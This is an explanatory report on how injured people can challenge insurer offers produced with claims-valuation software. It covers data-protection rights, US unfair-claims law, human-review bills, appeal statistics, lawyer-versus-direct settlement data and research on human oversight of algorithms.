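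The ICO does not treat automatically applying a simple rule that a person has set as a separate decision, and its example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. An insurer could argue that this exclusion covers looking up a sum in the whiplash tariff. Extracting the injury and expected recovery time from a medical report involves more analysis, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the whole process.

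None of this guidance is final. The ICO opened a consultation on it on March 31, 2026, and planned to use it for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated November 13, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

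### What a British insurer can keep back

A British claimant can ask for a copy of their data whether or not a decision was automated. However, UK law lets an organization withhold records of its intentions in a negotiation with the person if disclosing them would be likely to harm its position. The regulator's guidance on access requests gives the example of an injury claim, in which the insurer need not disclose an internal paper stating the most it would pay. Documents covered by legal privilege are also exempt.

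The top of a recommended range may well fall under the negotiation exemption, since it suggests how much the insurer is willing to pay. The adjuster's entries for injury codes, treatment dates and prognosis are harder to describe as the insurer's intentions. A claimant is therefore likely to do better by asking for the entries than for the range, and the entries are also the part that medical records can prove wrong.

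### Conduct rules and the ombudsman

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British insurers treat customers, requires them to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. These rules apply whatever software the insurer uses, so an insurer cannot defend an unreasonable rejection by saying that a program produced it.

These general rules mainly protect policyholders, but people injured by someone else's driving are also entitled to a response from the motor insurer within three months of their claim. If the insurer accepts liability and the damages have been quantified, it must make a reasoned offer. Otherwise it must give a reasoned reply to the points in the claim. A person whose neck still hurts after three months would probably get only a reply, because nobody can quantify the damages yet. The duty to give reasons does not require the insurer to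 disclose a score or a range.

Policyholders can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about a low payment as well as a denial, but third-party claimants generally can't, as the esure case showed. Regulations from 2002 let people injured on the road sue the other driver's insurer directly, but the rules on access to the ombudsman specifically exclude anyone relying on that right.

A third-party claimant can complain to the Information Commission free of charge. The Commission can look into whether an insurer withheld data, used health data without a valid basis or relied on a token human review. It does not decide what the injury is worth, so even a successful complaint may lead only to a new decision by a person, who could arrive at the same sum.

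## Insurance law and AI rules in the United States, 1988 to 2026

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's right to an explanation. Claimants who want to know how an insurer arrived at an offer rely mainly on state insurance law, most of which is older than machine learning. That law applies whatever software the insurer uses, but it protects policyholders much more than the people they injure.

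### Unfair claims practices laws

Most states have a law against unfair claims practices, based on a model act that the NAIC wrote. By 1988, 48 states had adopted the model, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988). California's version, in the California Insurance Code's *Section 790.03* (2011), lists 16 practices. Five of them matter most to someone disputing a valuation:

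- failing to adopt reasonable standards for investigating and processing claims promptly
- not attempting in good faith to reach a fair settlement once liability is reasonably clear
- forcing policyholders to sue by offering substantially less than they eventually recover
- failing to explain promptly a denial or a compromise offer
- directly advising a claimant not to hire a lawyer

In the 1990s, Allstate's adjusters told injured people that a lawyer would take a third of the settlement. Saying this comes close to the last of these but does not necessarily break the rule. The ban on forcing people to sue protects only policyholders, so it would not help the Utah driver against the other driver's insurer even if the crash had happened in California.

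The duty to explain works better for denials than for low offers. The insurer must give the basis it relied on "in the insurance policy, in relation to the facts or applicable law". If it refuses a claim because the policy excludes racing, it can point to the clause and the facts. But no clause sets the value of eight months of neck pain at $6,000. An adjuster could attribute the offer to the medical records and the length of treatment, which would tell the claimant almost nothing about the injury codes or dollar values. Even Allstate's 2010 promise to tell claimants about Colossus covered only the fact that adjusters might use it.

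California's claims regulations are more specific. An insurer that rejects any part of a first-party claim must list every factual and legal ground in writing, according to Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*. It must therefore give written reasons for cutting a policyholder's medical bill. The regulations also prohibit unreasonably low offers, and the factors for judging an offer include the likely jury verdict.

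Under the statute, an insurer commits an unfair practice only if it acts knowingly or so often that the conduct amounts to a general business practice. One low offer seldom proves either. Valuation software should make a general practice easier to prove, because a single setting can affect thousands of claims. But the evidence is in the insurer's files, and a claimant needs a lawsuit or a regulator to get it.

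### Moradi-Shalal and the end of third-party suits in California

For nine years, injured people in California could sue the other side's insurer for breaking these rules. In *Royal Globe* (1979), a bare majority of the state's supreme court held that the statute let both policyholders and third parties sue, and that one knowing violation was enough.

Parvaneh Moradi-Shalal relied on that decision. A driver insured by Fireman's Fund hit her car in July 1983. Her lawyers sent the insurer evidence of her losses in April 1984 and asked it to settle. After hearing nothing, they wrote again in June and then sued the driver. The case settled in September for $1,800 less than her first demand, according to the lawyers at the hearing. She then sued Fireman's Fund for ignoring her lawyers and failing to settle fairly, and asked for compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages.

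The court used her case to overrule *Royal Globe*. Courts in 19 other states had considered whether their versions of the model act allowed private suits, and 17 had said no. The NAIC had deleted a proposal for private suits while drafting the model. The court also cited commentators who thought that *Royal Globe* encouraged two lawsuits over one accident and pushed insurers into inflated settlements, though it admitted it could not verify all of this. Another objection was that an insurer's duty to defend its policyholder would conflict with a duty to the person suing that policyholder.

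The conflict of interest is a real problem. The point about inflated settlements is harder to judge, because the threat of a second lawsuit would also have raised offers that were too low. The decision left third parties with little leverage over an insurer that delays. It also took away their best chance of seeing how the insurer valued claims in general.

The majority expected the Insurance Commissioner to enforce the statute instead. The dissent doubted this would happen because it had found no published appeal decisions about such discipline. The majority replied that the absence of such decisions proved very little. The maximum fine at the time was $55,000, for willfully violating an order to stop, and an insurer could lose its license for up to a year for repeated violations. Continuum forecast that Colossus would save Allstate more than 5,000 times the maximum fine.

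The new rule applied only to lawsuits filed later. For pending lawsuits, the court required that a judge or jury had first found the driver liable. Moradi-Shalal had settled, and so lost under the old rule too.

### Who can sue for bad faith

The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *Zephyr Park v. Superior Court* (1989) that policyholders had also lost the right to sue under the statute. They could still bring the older bad-faith suit, based on the duty of good faith that courts read into every insurance contract. A policyholder who wins can recover more than the unpaid benefit, including punitive damages in cases of fraud, oppression or malice.

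The statute still helps them indirectly. Justia's *CACI No. 2337. Factors to Consider in Evaluating Insurer's Conduct* is an instruction that California judges can read to juries in these cases. Its factors for deciding whether the insurer behaved reasonably include many of the same unfair practices, such as failing to explain a denial or a compromise offer.

In Georgia, an insurer that refuses in bad faith to pay a policyholder owes the loss, the policyholder's legal fees and a penalty of up to $5,000 or half the loss, whichever is greater. This can make a modest claim worth pursuing, since a policyholder with a $6,000 claim could recover $11,000 plus legal fees.

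However, the standard is hard for claimants to meet because the insurer usually loses only if it had no reasonable basis for its position. Software can provide a reasonable basis, as GEICO's price comparison helped to do in *GEICO v. Green*.

The table uses NAIC's *Private Rights of Action for Unfair Claims Settlement Practices* (2023), a chart of each state's law.

| State | Policyholder against their own insurer | Injured person against the other driver's insurer |
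|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, under the common law | No |
| Utah | Yes, for breach of contract | No |
| New York | Only an ordinary contract claim | No |
| Florida | Yes | Yes |
| Kentucky | Yes | Yes |
| Massachusetts | Yes | Yes |
| New Mexico | Yes | Yes, once the case against the driver is over |

Most states bar third-party suits against insurers, as in the first three rows. The Utah driver could sue their own insurer over unpaid PIP benefits but not the other driver's insurer over the $9,100 offer. Massachusetts has allowed third-party suits for decades. PropertyCasualty360's *Ding Dong the Wicked Witch Isn't Quite Dead Yet* (2011) cites a 2010 decision in which the state's highest court let a third-party claimant sue the fund that pays claims against insolvent insurers.

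In some states, a third party can sometimes acquire the policyholder's right to sue the insurer. Suppose an injured person offers to settle for the other driver's full $30,000 policy limit, but the insurer's software recommends $22,000 and the insurer refuses. A jury then awards $70,000. The driver personally owes $40,000 and may have a bad-faith claim against the insurer for refusing the offer. The driver can transfer that claim to the injured person, often in return for a promise not to collect the $40,000. Hom, in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies*, discussed this as one of the alternatives left to Californians after 1988. According to the NAIC chart, Alaska and Hawaii also allow it.

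An assignment helps people with serious injuries but not someone whose neck sprain is worth $16,000, because a verdict of that size is below the policy limit and the driver owes nothing.

### The 2023 model bulletin

Regulators began adapting these laws to AI by reminding insurers that the laws still applied. On December 4, 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a text that each state's regulator can issue to the insurers it licenses. NAIC (2026) listed 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted it by May 1, 2026. Only Hawaii had joined after March 2025. NAIC (2026) also listed California, Colorado, New York and Texas as having their own rules or guidance. Utah was on neither list.

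PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024) explains that the bulletin tells insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the unfair trade practices acts. The bulletin lists claim management among the uses of AI, so it applies to auto injury claims, and to workers' compensation claims handled by a licensed insurer. Regulators may ask for documents on how the insurer developed, governs and uses its AI. They may also ask how it vetted its vendors, according to Quarles' *States Adopt NAIC Model Bulletin on Insurers' Use of AI*, which advises insurers to write audit rights into vendor contracts.

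The bulletin gives claimants no new right. It defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer by violating existing standards, so a low offer that breaks no rule does not count. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) had seen no significant enforcement in the adopting states by May 2025. A claimant can at most mention the bulletin in a complaint and ask the regulator to find out what part a program played in the decision, but the regulator doesn't have to share the answer.

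### The regulators' evaluation tool

Documents from insurers are of little use to examiners who don't know what to look for. In 2025 an NAIC working group proposed a set of questions and forms about an insurer's AI. The group now calls this set the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Supplement (AIRES). Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

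Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that insurers' trade groups had heavily criticized the pilot and that ten companies were due to take part. Coverager reported that some states added the supplement to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it out as a one-off questionnaire. The supplement does not certify or rate products. In September 2026, the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its fall meeting.

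The supplement could give examiners a standard way to ask about a model's data and controls, which the Allstate examination lacked. Its value to injured people is limited, however. No state has to use it (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, 2025). States also rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, so a claimant's lawyer could not read them.

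In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Laws that require a human decision

Some states have gone further and require a person to make certain denials. California's SB 1120, the best known of these laws, has since January 2025 allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to decide that a patient's care is not medically necessary. An algorithm can assist but cannot deny, delay or change care on that ground. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025. All four laws apply to health insurance, so they would not stop a program from cutting a PIP bill or recommending $9,100 for a sprained neck.

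Injured workers in California already had similar protection. The state's workers' compensation law allows only a licensed physician to refuse or change treatment that the worker's doctor has requested. This rule does not govern how software estimates disability or assigns claims to staff.

Florida came close to passing a much broader law. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have covered insurers in general, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations. It would have allowed AI to recommend a denial or a reduced payment but not to be the sole basis for one. The business group AIF opposed the bill, according to its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026). The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on March 5, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). A Senate bill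 on the same subject died in another committee the same day.

Colorado has two sets of rules. One is an insurance regulation against unfair discrimination by algorithms and outside consumer data. It has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private car insurers and health plans since October 2025. It requires insurers to govern and test their systems, but gives claimants no right to a human decision. The other is a general AI law, which as passed in 2024 required companies to explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal with human review. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, while businesses pressed for a rewrite, so the text may have changed. The delay mattered less for injury claims because the 2024 law treated insurers as compliant if the separate insurance rules applied to them.

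| Law | Auto injury claims | Workers' compensation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | No | No | In force since January 2025 |
| California workers' compensation law | No | Yes, for refusals of treatment | In force |
| Florida HB 527 | Yes, for denials and reduced payments | Yes, the same | Died in the Senate in March 2026 |
| Colorado insurance regulation | Yes, against unfair discrimination | No | Extended to car insurers in October 2025 |

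### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Two attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters of a similar ban could not get it into that year's defense bill.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a light national framework and for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to bring those challenges, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By late October 2026, states had adopted 280 AI-related bills that year, up from 227 in all of 2025, although the largest group concerned deepfakes.

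Claims laws would be hard for this campaign to attack. Unfair claims practices acts do not mention AI, and a duty to explain a denial applies equally to human decisions. Also, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law does not normally displace state insurance regulation unless it specifically relates to insurance. Laws like HB 527, which single out AI, would be easier to attack than the older rules, but they too regulate insurance.

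### What a real human review involves

Florida's bill failed, but it is useful because it specified the human reviewer's duties. Before refusing or reducing a payment, the reviewer would have had to analyze the facts and the policy independently of the AI, check its output for accuracy, and decide that the insurer should not pay. The insurer would have had to record the reviewer's name, the date and time, and the basis for the decision, including what the AI contributed. A denial letter would have given the policyholder an identifier for the reviewer and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

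The word "independently" matters most, because an adjuster who sees a recommended $9,100 before opening the medical file will tend to look for reasons to agree with it. An insurer could avoid this by having the adjuster enter an assessment before seeing the program's figure.

The bill had gaps. Its reviewer needed only the authority to adjust or deny claims, so an adjuster could have rejected a surgeon's opinion on a disc injury. It set no limit on the reviewer's workload, and an insurer could have printed the statement about AI on every letter. It governed denials and reduced payments under a policy, which would have covered a cut to a PIP bill but might not have covered a low offer to a third party. However, it defined AI as a machine-based system whose outputs, such as recommendations, influence decisions, which is arguably broad enough to include Colossus.

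An insurer's records could show that a review was nominal, most simply by the time spent. An adjuster who signs 160 refusals in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, too little to read a 120-page file. Other signs are that the reviewer never opened the scan report, used the same wording in every file, or needed a supervisor's approval only to pay more than the program suggested, as Farmers' adjusters did with Colossus.

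Override rates (how often people change the program's result) are harder to interpret. If reviewers change 10 of 1,000 recommended cuts, they may be approving cuts without checking them, or the program may be right 99% of the time. Reversals after complaints don't show which, since people tend to dispute the clearest mistakes. A better test is to give a random sample of the same files to adjusters who have not seen the recommendation. If they would have changed 150 in every 1,000, the original reviewers were probably not checking the cuts properly.

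### Getting the software's records through discovery

Claimants cannot run that test themselves, but a lawsuit can force an insurer to hand over some of the data. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to ask for AI training data. They argue that software built to optimize payouts may support a bad-faith claim, and that the limits an insurer sets on the software's use may conflict with the insurer's duty of good faith. The table lists what such requests could reveal and the likely objections.

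| Request | What it could reveal | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether low payments to people without lawyers pulled the forecast down | It contains other people's medical records |
| Settings, such as dollar values, thresholds and instructions to staff | Whether the insurer chose values below what it had been paying | Trade secret |
| Override rates, upward and downward | Whether adjusters ever depart from the output | A low rate may mean the program is accurate |
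| The log for this claim | What the adjuster entered, when, and whether the value changed | Few good ones in a policyholder's own case |

The log is the best place to start because it is small, it concerns only the claimant, and medical records can prove it wrong. The other requests are more useful for showing a general practice, but insurers resist them more strongly.

Trade secrecy rarely defeats a disclosure request completely, because American courts can issue a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts see the material but not share it. Such an order helps only the person who is suing. In the *Hensley* case, millions of pages about Colossus stayed confidential after the insurers settled, so the next claimant's lawyer had to start again.

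Most third-party claimants never get that far, because they sue the driver, not the insurer. California also bars evidence that the driver had insurance when it is offered to prove negligence. In the *Royal Globe* era, the court also worried that letting a claimant demand documents from the insurer too early would hamper the driver's defense.

### The UnitedHealth suit

The best-known American lawsuit over an algorithm in claims handling concerns health insurance. In November 2023 the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans under the federal health program for older Americans, sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing care a patient would need, then stopped paying around the end of that period even when the patient's doctors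 disagreed. According to the complaint, staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth said the tool serves as a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could ask whether it had kept that promise without deciding whether each patient had needed the care. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, but the families could keep seeking evidence of how the company used the program.

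Yvonne Green's case against GEICO failed partly because her policy did not promise that an adjuster or a doctor would review her claim. Policyholders with an injury claim can check whether their own policy makes this promise. A third-party claimant has no such promise to enforce.

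## How often claimants contest, and what they gain

Private insurers rarely publish how many injured people dispute an offer or how much more they receive. Some of the most detailed public figures come from the online portal for minor road injuries in England and Wales, which opened in 2021 alongside the whiplash tariff.

### Disputes in the whiplash portal

Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026) covers April to June 2026, when claimants submitted 56,812 claims, 12.6% of them without a lawyer or other representative. Insurers made 36,409 decisions on liability. They accepted full or partial liability in 79% of cases, denied it in 5,703, and disputed in another 2,074 that the accident had caused the injury.

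| April to June 2026 | No representative | Represented |
|---|---|---|
| Claims submitted | 7,184 | 49,628 |
| Liability decisions | 4,093 | 32,316 |
| Liability denied or cause disputed | 440 (11%) | 7,337 (23%) |
| Settlements | 3,242 | 21,719 |
| Claims that left the portal for court | 94 | 5,560 |
| Average days to settle, June | 173 | 386 |

Insurers disputed claims from people with lawyers twice as often as claims from people without them. The figures fit two explanations. People whose accidents are open to argument may be more likely to find a lawyer, or insurers may treat claims from law firms with more suspicion.

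Unrepresented claimants go to court much less often than represented ones. For every 100 claims that insurers disputed, 21 unrepresented claims left the portal for court, compared with 76 represented ones. This comparison is rough, since some people go to court over the amount and others are responding to a refusal from an earlier quarter, but the difference is large. The portal does not publish what happens in court, so its data don't show whether the people who sued did better. Personal injury claims of all kinds in the County Court fell 37% in a year, to 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

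Many claimants do nothing after a refusal. At the end of June the portal held 32,697 dormant claims in which the insurer had rejected liability and the claimant had not decided how to proceed. They had been waiting an average of 586 days. Unrepresented people had made 2,393 of them, about two years' worth of refusals at the current rate. Some of these people have probably dropped a weak claim without closing the file, and others may not know the next step is theirs. Lack of advice can't be the whole explanation, because law firms and other representatives were handling 93% of the dormant claims. If nobody starts court proceedings, the portal closes a claim three years and three months after the accident.

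Insurers can also remove claims from the portal. Of the 1,465 unrepresented claims that left without a settlement, insurers removed 952. They can do so if they think the injury is worth more than £5,000, if they allege fraud after seeing the medical report, or if the facts or the law are complex. Some removals follow an agreement outside the portal. Otherwise, the claimant has to pursue the claim by a more complicated route.

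Claimants often ask for more than the tariff sum but seldom get it. In the spring quarter, 38% of unrepresented claimants and 24% of represented ones asked for the extra payment of up to 20% for exceptional injuries or circumstances. Since 2021, only 1.7% of settlements have included this payment, which averaged about £160. The request and settlement figures cover different claims, so 1.7% is not a success rate, but it suggests that claimants without exceptional injuries or circumstances are unlikely to get the payment.

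Injuries outside the tariff involve more money. About 73% of new claims list at least one, but only 41% of settlements since 2021 include a payment for one. This may be partly because older claims listed fewer such injuries. Another possible reason is that half of non-tariff injuries never reach the medical report, as Verisk found. The average payment for these injuries is about £1,075, compared with £750 for the whiplash itself, so a claimant who lets a bruised knee drop out of the claim can lose more than half its value.

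The tariff should make a low offer easy to spot. Legal Futures' *Average settlement time in whiplash portal shoots up to 609 days* quotes a claimant lawyer, Hancock, who complained that insurers routinely offered less than the correct tariff sum and often left lawyers no choice but to sue. The portal publishes settlements but not first offers, so its data can't confirm or refute this.

### Reviews in New Zealand and Queensland

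In New Zealand, ACC pays for the independent review of a disputed decision, and the reviewer must decide within 28 days of the hearing, according to ACC's *Request an independent review* (2025). The next step is the District Court, where the claimant may have to pay costs.

ACC's *Quarter Three Performance Report* (2026) puts the share of reviews that ended in ACC's favor at 92.8%, against a target of more than 86%. This measure counts every case resolved before a hearing as a result for ACC, along with the cases ACC wins in front of a reviewer, so the remaining one in fourteen is not a reliable estimate of claimants' chance of success.

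Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people ask for a review, 60 cases end before the hearing, and ACC loses 7 of the 40 that go ahead. ACC's measure would be 93%, but claimants would have won 17.5% of the hearings. If ACC had also backed down in 10 of the 60 early cases, 17 of the 100 people would have gained something. ACC's headline figure of 92.8% does not separate these groups, so it does not give claimants the success rate at hearings, which they need when deciding whether to go through with one.

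ACC's internal records use separate codes for decisions overturned because they were incorrect and decisions overturned because of new information, according to its reply to an information request about 72 reviews. Jacob Hamlin's win, which followed a new specialist assessment, looks like the second kind. If ACC published both rates for all reviews, claimants could see how often its first decision was wrong on the evidence it already had, and how often a new medical report changed the outcome.

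Claims with a review take 121 days to resolve on average. That is shorter than the six to eight months an advocate estimated, perhaps because the average includes people who withdraw early. Someone who has lost weekly payments may still have to live on savings for four months.

Injured workers in Queensland are contesting more decisions. WorkSafe Queensland's *Dispute resolution services* reported that applications for review in 2025–26 were running 27.1% above the previous year's monthly average, while completed reviews had risen by only 3.6%. If that continues, waits will grow. About 10% of reviews go on to appeal. Nearly half of appellants represent themselves, and 61% of appeals concern psychological injuries, where cause is often hard to prove. These figures don't show how often claimants succeed.

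### What a lawyer adds to a settlement

Queensland also has some of the clearest public data on lawyers and injury settlements. People injured by a driver there can claim on the driver's compulsory third-party (CTP) insurance, either directly from the insurer or through a lawyer. According to *Annual CTP scheme insights* (2026) from MAIC, the state's regulator, about a third claim directly, and direct claims rose by about 7% in a year as insurers encouraged them.

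People with lawyers received a raw average of A$84,196 and people without them A$10,429, according to QLS Proctor's *The gap we can't afford to ignore* (2025). QLS Proctor is the journal of the state's law society, which has an obvious interest in that comparison. So does Schultz (2026), whose *Qld motorists going it alone in CTP claims are losing out* accuses insurers of exploiting people who claim alone. The underlying figures, however, come from the regulator.

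Claimants with lawyers still receive more on average after paying legal fees. In the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Self-represented CTP claimants v insurers* (2025), Greg Spinda, a partner in Schultz's firm, worked through one quarter's averages, which were A$99,000 for claimants with lawyers and A$13,000 for those without. He deducted half for the lawyer, A$5,000 for a medical expert and A$1,000 owed to the public health insurer. That leaves A$43,500, or 3.3 times the average for claimants without lawyers. Queensland caps fees at half of what remains after refunds and expenses, so the client would keep at least A$46,500.

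These figures don't show that a lawyer would have raised a particular claim from A$13,000 to A$99,000. MAIC points out that people often seek legal help when their claim is more complex. Someone facing surgery will probably see more need for a lawyer than someone with a stiff neck who is soon back at work.

Spinda responds that the gap persists among claims with the same severity rating. In the lowest of the regulator's bands, represented people received about 7.5 times as much as unrepresented people. This is better evidence than the overall average, but Spinda also calls the band very broad and says it includes injuries most people would not consider minor. An invented band of 100 people shows why that matters. Half have injuries worth A$10,000 and half have injuries worth A$70,000, and everyone receives exactly what their injury is worth, with or without a lawyer.

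| | A$10,000 injuries | A$70,000 injuries | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed directly | 40 people | 5 people | A$16,667 |
| Hired a lawyer | 10 people | 45 people | A$59,091 |

In this example, people with lawyers receive 3.5 times as much, although the lawyers added nothing. Sorting within a band could therefore produce a large part of the Queensland gap, though a ratio of 7.5 would take more extreme sorting. The same doubt applies to the Insurance Research Council's US estimate, which is also 3.5 times.

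In the whiplash portal, by contrast, represented and unrepresented claimants have settled for almost the same amounts since 2021. Under the tariff, unrepresented claimants received an average of £750 and represented ones £748, as expected when the amounts are fixed and a lawyer cannot negotiate them. For injuries outside the tariff, which are negotiable, the averages were £1,079 and £1,073. If a lawyer took 25% of the £1,821 that a represented claimant received on average for both, the client would keep £1,366, about £460 less than someone who claimed alone.

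Even this comparison is imperfect, because it leaves out lost earnings and claims that went to court, where most claimants had lawyers. The £5,000 limit also excludes the injuries for which lawyers might matter most. The two countries' figures are still compatible, because a lawyer can raise a payment only where the amount is open to argument and large enough to justify arguing, which fits a disputed disc injury better than a four-month sprain. A trial that offered free lawyers to randomly chosen claimants would properly measure the effect of having a lawyer.

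Treatment may be the larger loss for people who claim alone. Spinda found that insurers funded 3.17 times as much treatment and rehabilitation for represented claimants. In QLS Proctor, medical and related expenses averaged A$55,311 for represented claimants and A$6,378 for direct claimants, a difference of almost nine times, so the two articles' figures must cover different things. People with worse injuries need more treatment, but direct claimants may also not know what to ask for.

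### Health insurance appeals in the United States

American health insurance has better data on appeals than any injury scheme. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, covers plans that people buy on the federal government's website. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, 19% of the total. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%.

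KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed. Its counts (165,863 upheld out of 262,982) give 63%, so 34% to 37% of appeals succeeded. A patient who loses can sometimes go to an independent reviewer, but only 5,881 did, about 4% of those who lost. Many may not have known they could. In a 2023 survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to an outside review, and 51% were unsure.

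Not every denial was worth appealing. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, accounted for a quarter of the recorded reasons, while lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5%. If a clinic corrects a misspelled name by filing a new claim, the insurer may pay the second claim while the first stays in the data as a denial.

### Why a high overturn rate can mislead

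Even if a third of appeals succeed, the data don't show that a third of all denials, or 28 million, were wrong. People tend to appeal when they have a good reason to, such as a doctor who supports them or an obvious mistake in the letter. An insurer that wrongly denied only 100 of 1,000 claims could still lose a third of its appeals if the wrongly denied claimants were much more likely to appeal.

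| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Overturned | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and ten claimants appeal and six win. The overturn rate is 60%, but the error rate is 10%. Another insurer could deny 1,000 claims, 600 of them wrongly, and have the same appeal results, so the appeals alone can't distinguish the two insurers. A low appeal rate isn't evidence that the first insurer was right either, because the appeal figures leave out the 94 people who were wrongly denied and didn't appeal.

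Overturn rates also change for reasons that may be unrelated to accuracy. In 2023 insurers upheld 56% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, so 44% of appeals succeeded. The next year only 34% did, though the share of claims denied hardly changed. A successful appeal may also rest on a scan that the insurer had never seen, in which case the first decision was reasonable at the time.

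To learn the real error rate, an insurer would have to reopen a random sample of uncontested decisions. ACC does something like this every week with the claims its software accepts. Doing the same for refusals and low offers would be more useful to claimants.

### Experiments on explanations and human review

Controlled experiments can show whether an explanation or a human reviewer helps anyone find a mistake, which appeal statistics can't. The three experiments below did not involve injury claims.

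In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Across several experiments with 3,800 participants, the models made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether participants could see how the model combined them. People shown a simple model whose workings were visible were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. An adjuster or claimant who receives a full printout might have the same trouble.

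Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and explaining the AI's output made no significant difference. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so people may now be the better judge in fewer tasks. Human review should still help most where the reviewer has information the program lacks, such as why a patient missed seven weeks of physiotherapy.

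Appeal channels have had less testing of this kind. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues had 267 people judge fictional loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured how fair the process seemed, not whether appeals corrected wrong decisions. An insurer's appeal form could therefore make claimants more satisfied while changing very few outcomes.

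### What an injured person can do at each stage

The evidence is strongest for getting the medical record right before the insurer values the claim. For the Utah driver, this means checking that the doctor's notes mention the numb arm and explain any gap in treatment. Verisk's figures on injuries missing from medical reports support this step.

When an offer arrives, a claimant can ask in writing whether a program helped to produce it. It is more useful to ask which diagnoses, treatment dates, prognosis, accepted bills and share of fault the adjuster entered. Data protection law in the EU and the UK supports a request for these entries, while an American adjuster may refuse. Nobody has measured whether asking raises offers, but it takes only an email.

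If an entry is wrong, the driver can send the page that proves it and ask for a person, not just the software, to value the claim again. Most of the evidence that new medical reports reverse decisions comes from individual cases like Hamlin's, but these cases are consistent with the reviewers' role.

The driver should not sign a release while symptoms are still changing. This advice is based on how releases work, not on any study. The driver can wait only until Utah's four-year deadline for suing. Injured workers and ACC clients have much shorter deadlines for requesting a review, so they should file first and gather evidence afterward.

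A complaint to a regulator can work when the insurer has broken a rule, as the reopened claims in Minnesota show, but it probably won't work when the offer is merely low.

That leaves hiring a lawyer or suing alone. Suppose the $9,100 offer stands, the claim is worth $16,000, and a lawyer would charge a third.

| What the driver does | Payment | The driver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | $9,100 | $9,100 |
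| Hires a lawyer, who gets $12,600 | $12,600 | $8,400 |
| Hires a lawyer, who gets the full value | $16,000 | $10,667 |
| Wins in full in small claims court | $16,000 | $16,000, less court costs |

The driver gains only if the lawyer gets more than $13,650. For a claim of this size, the driver could end up with more money in small claims court, but would have to prove the injury without help. If the driver may have a disc injury, the claim could be worth several times as much and would need expert medical evidence, so the driver should talk to a lawyer before signing. Many lawyers offer a free first consultation.
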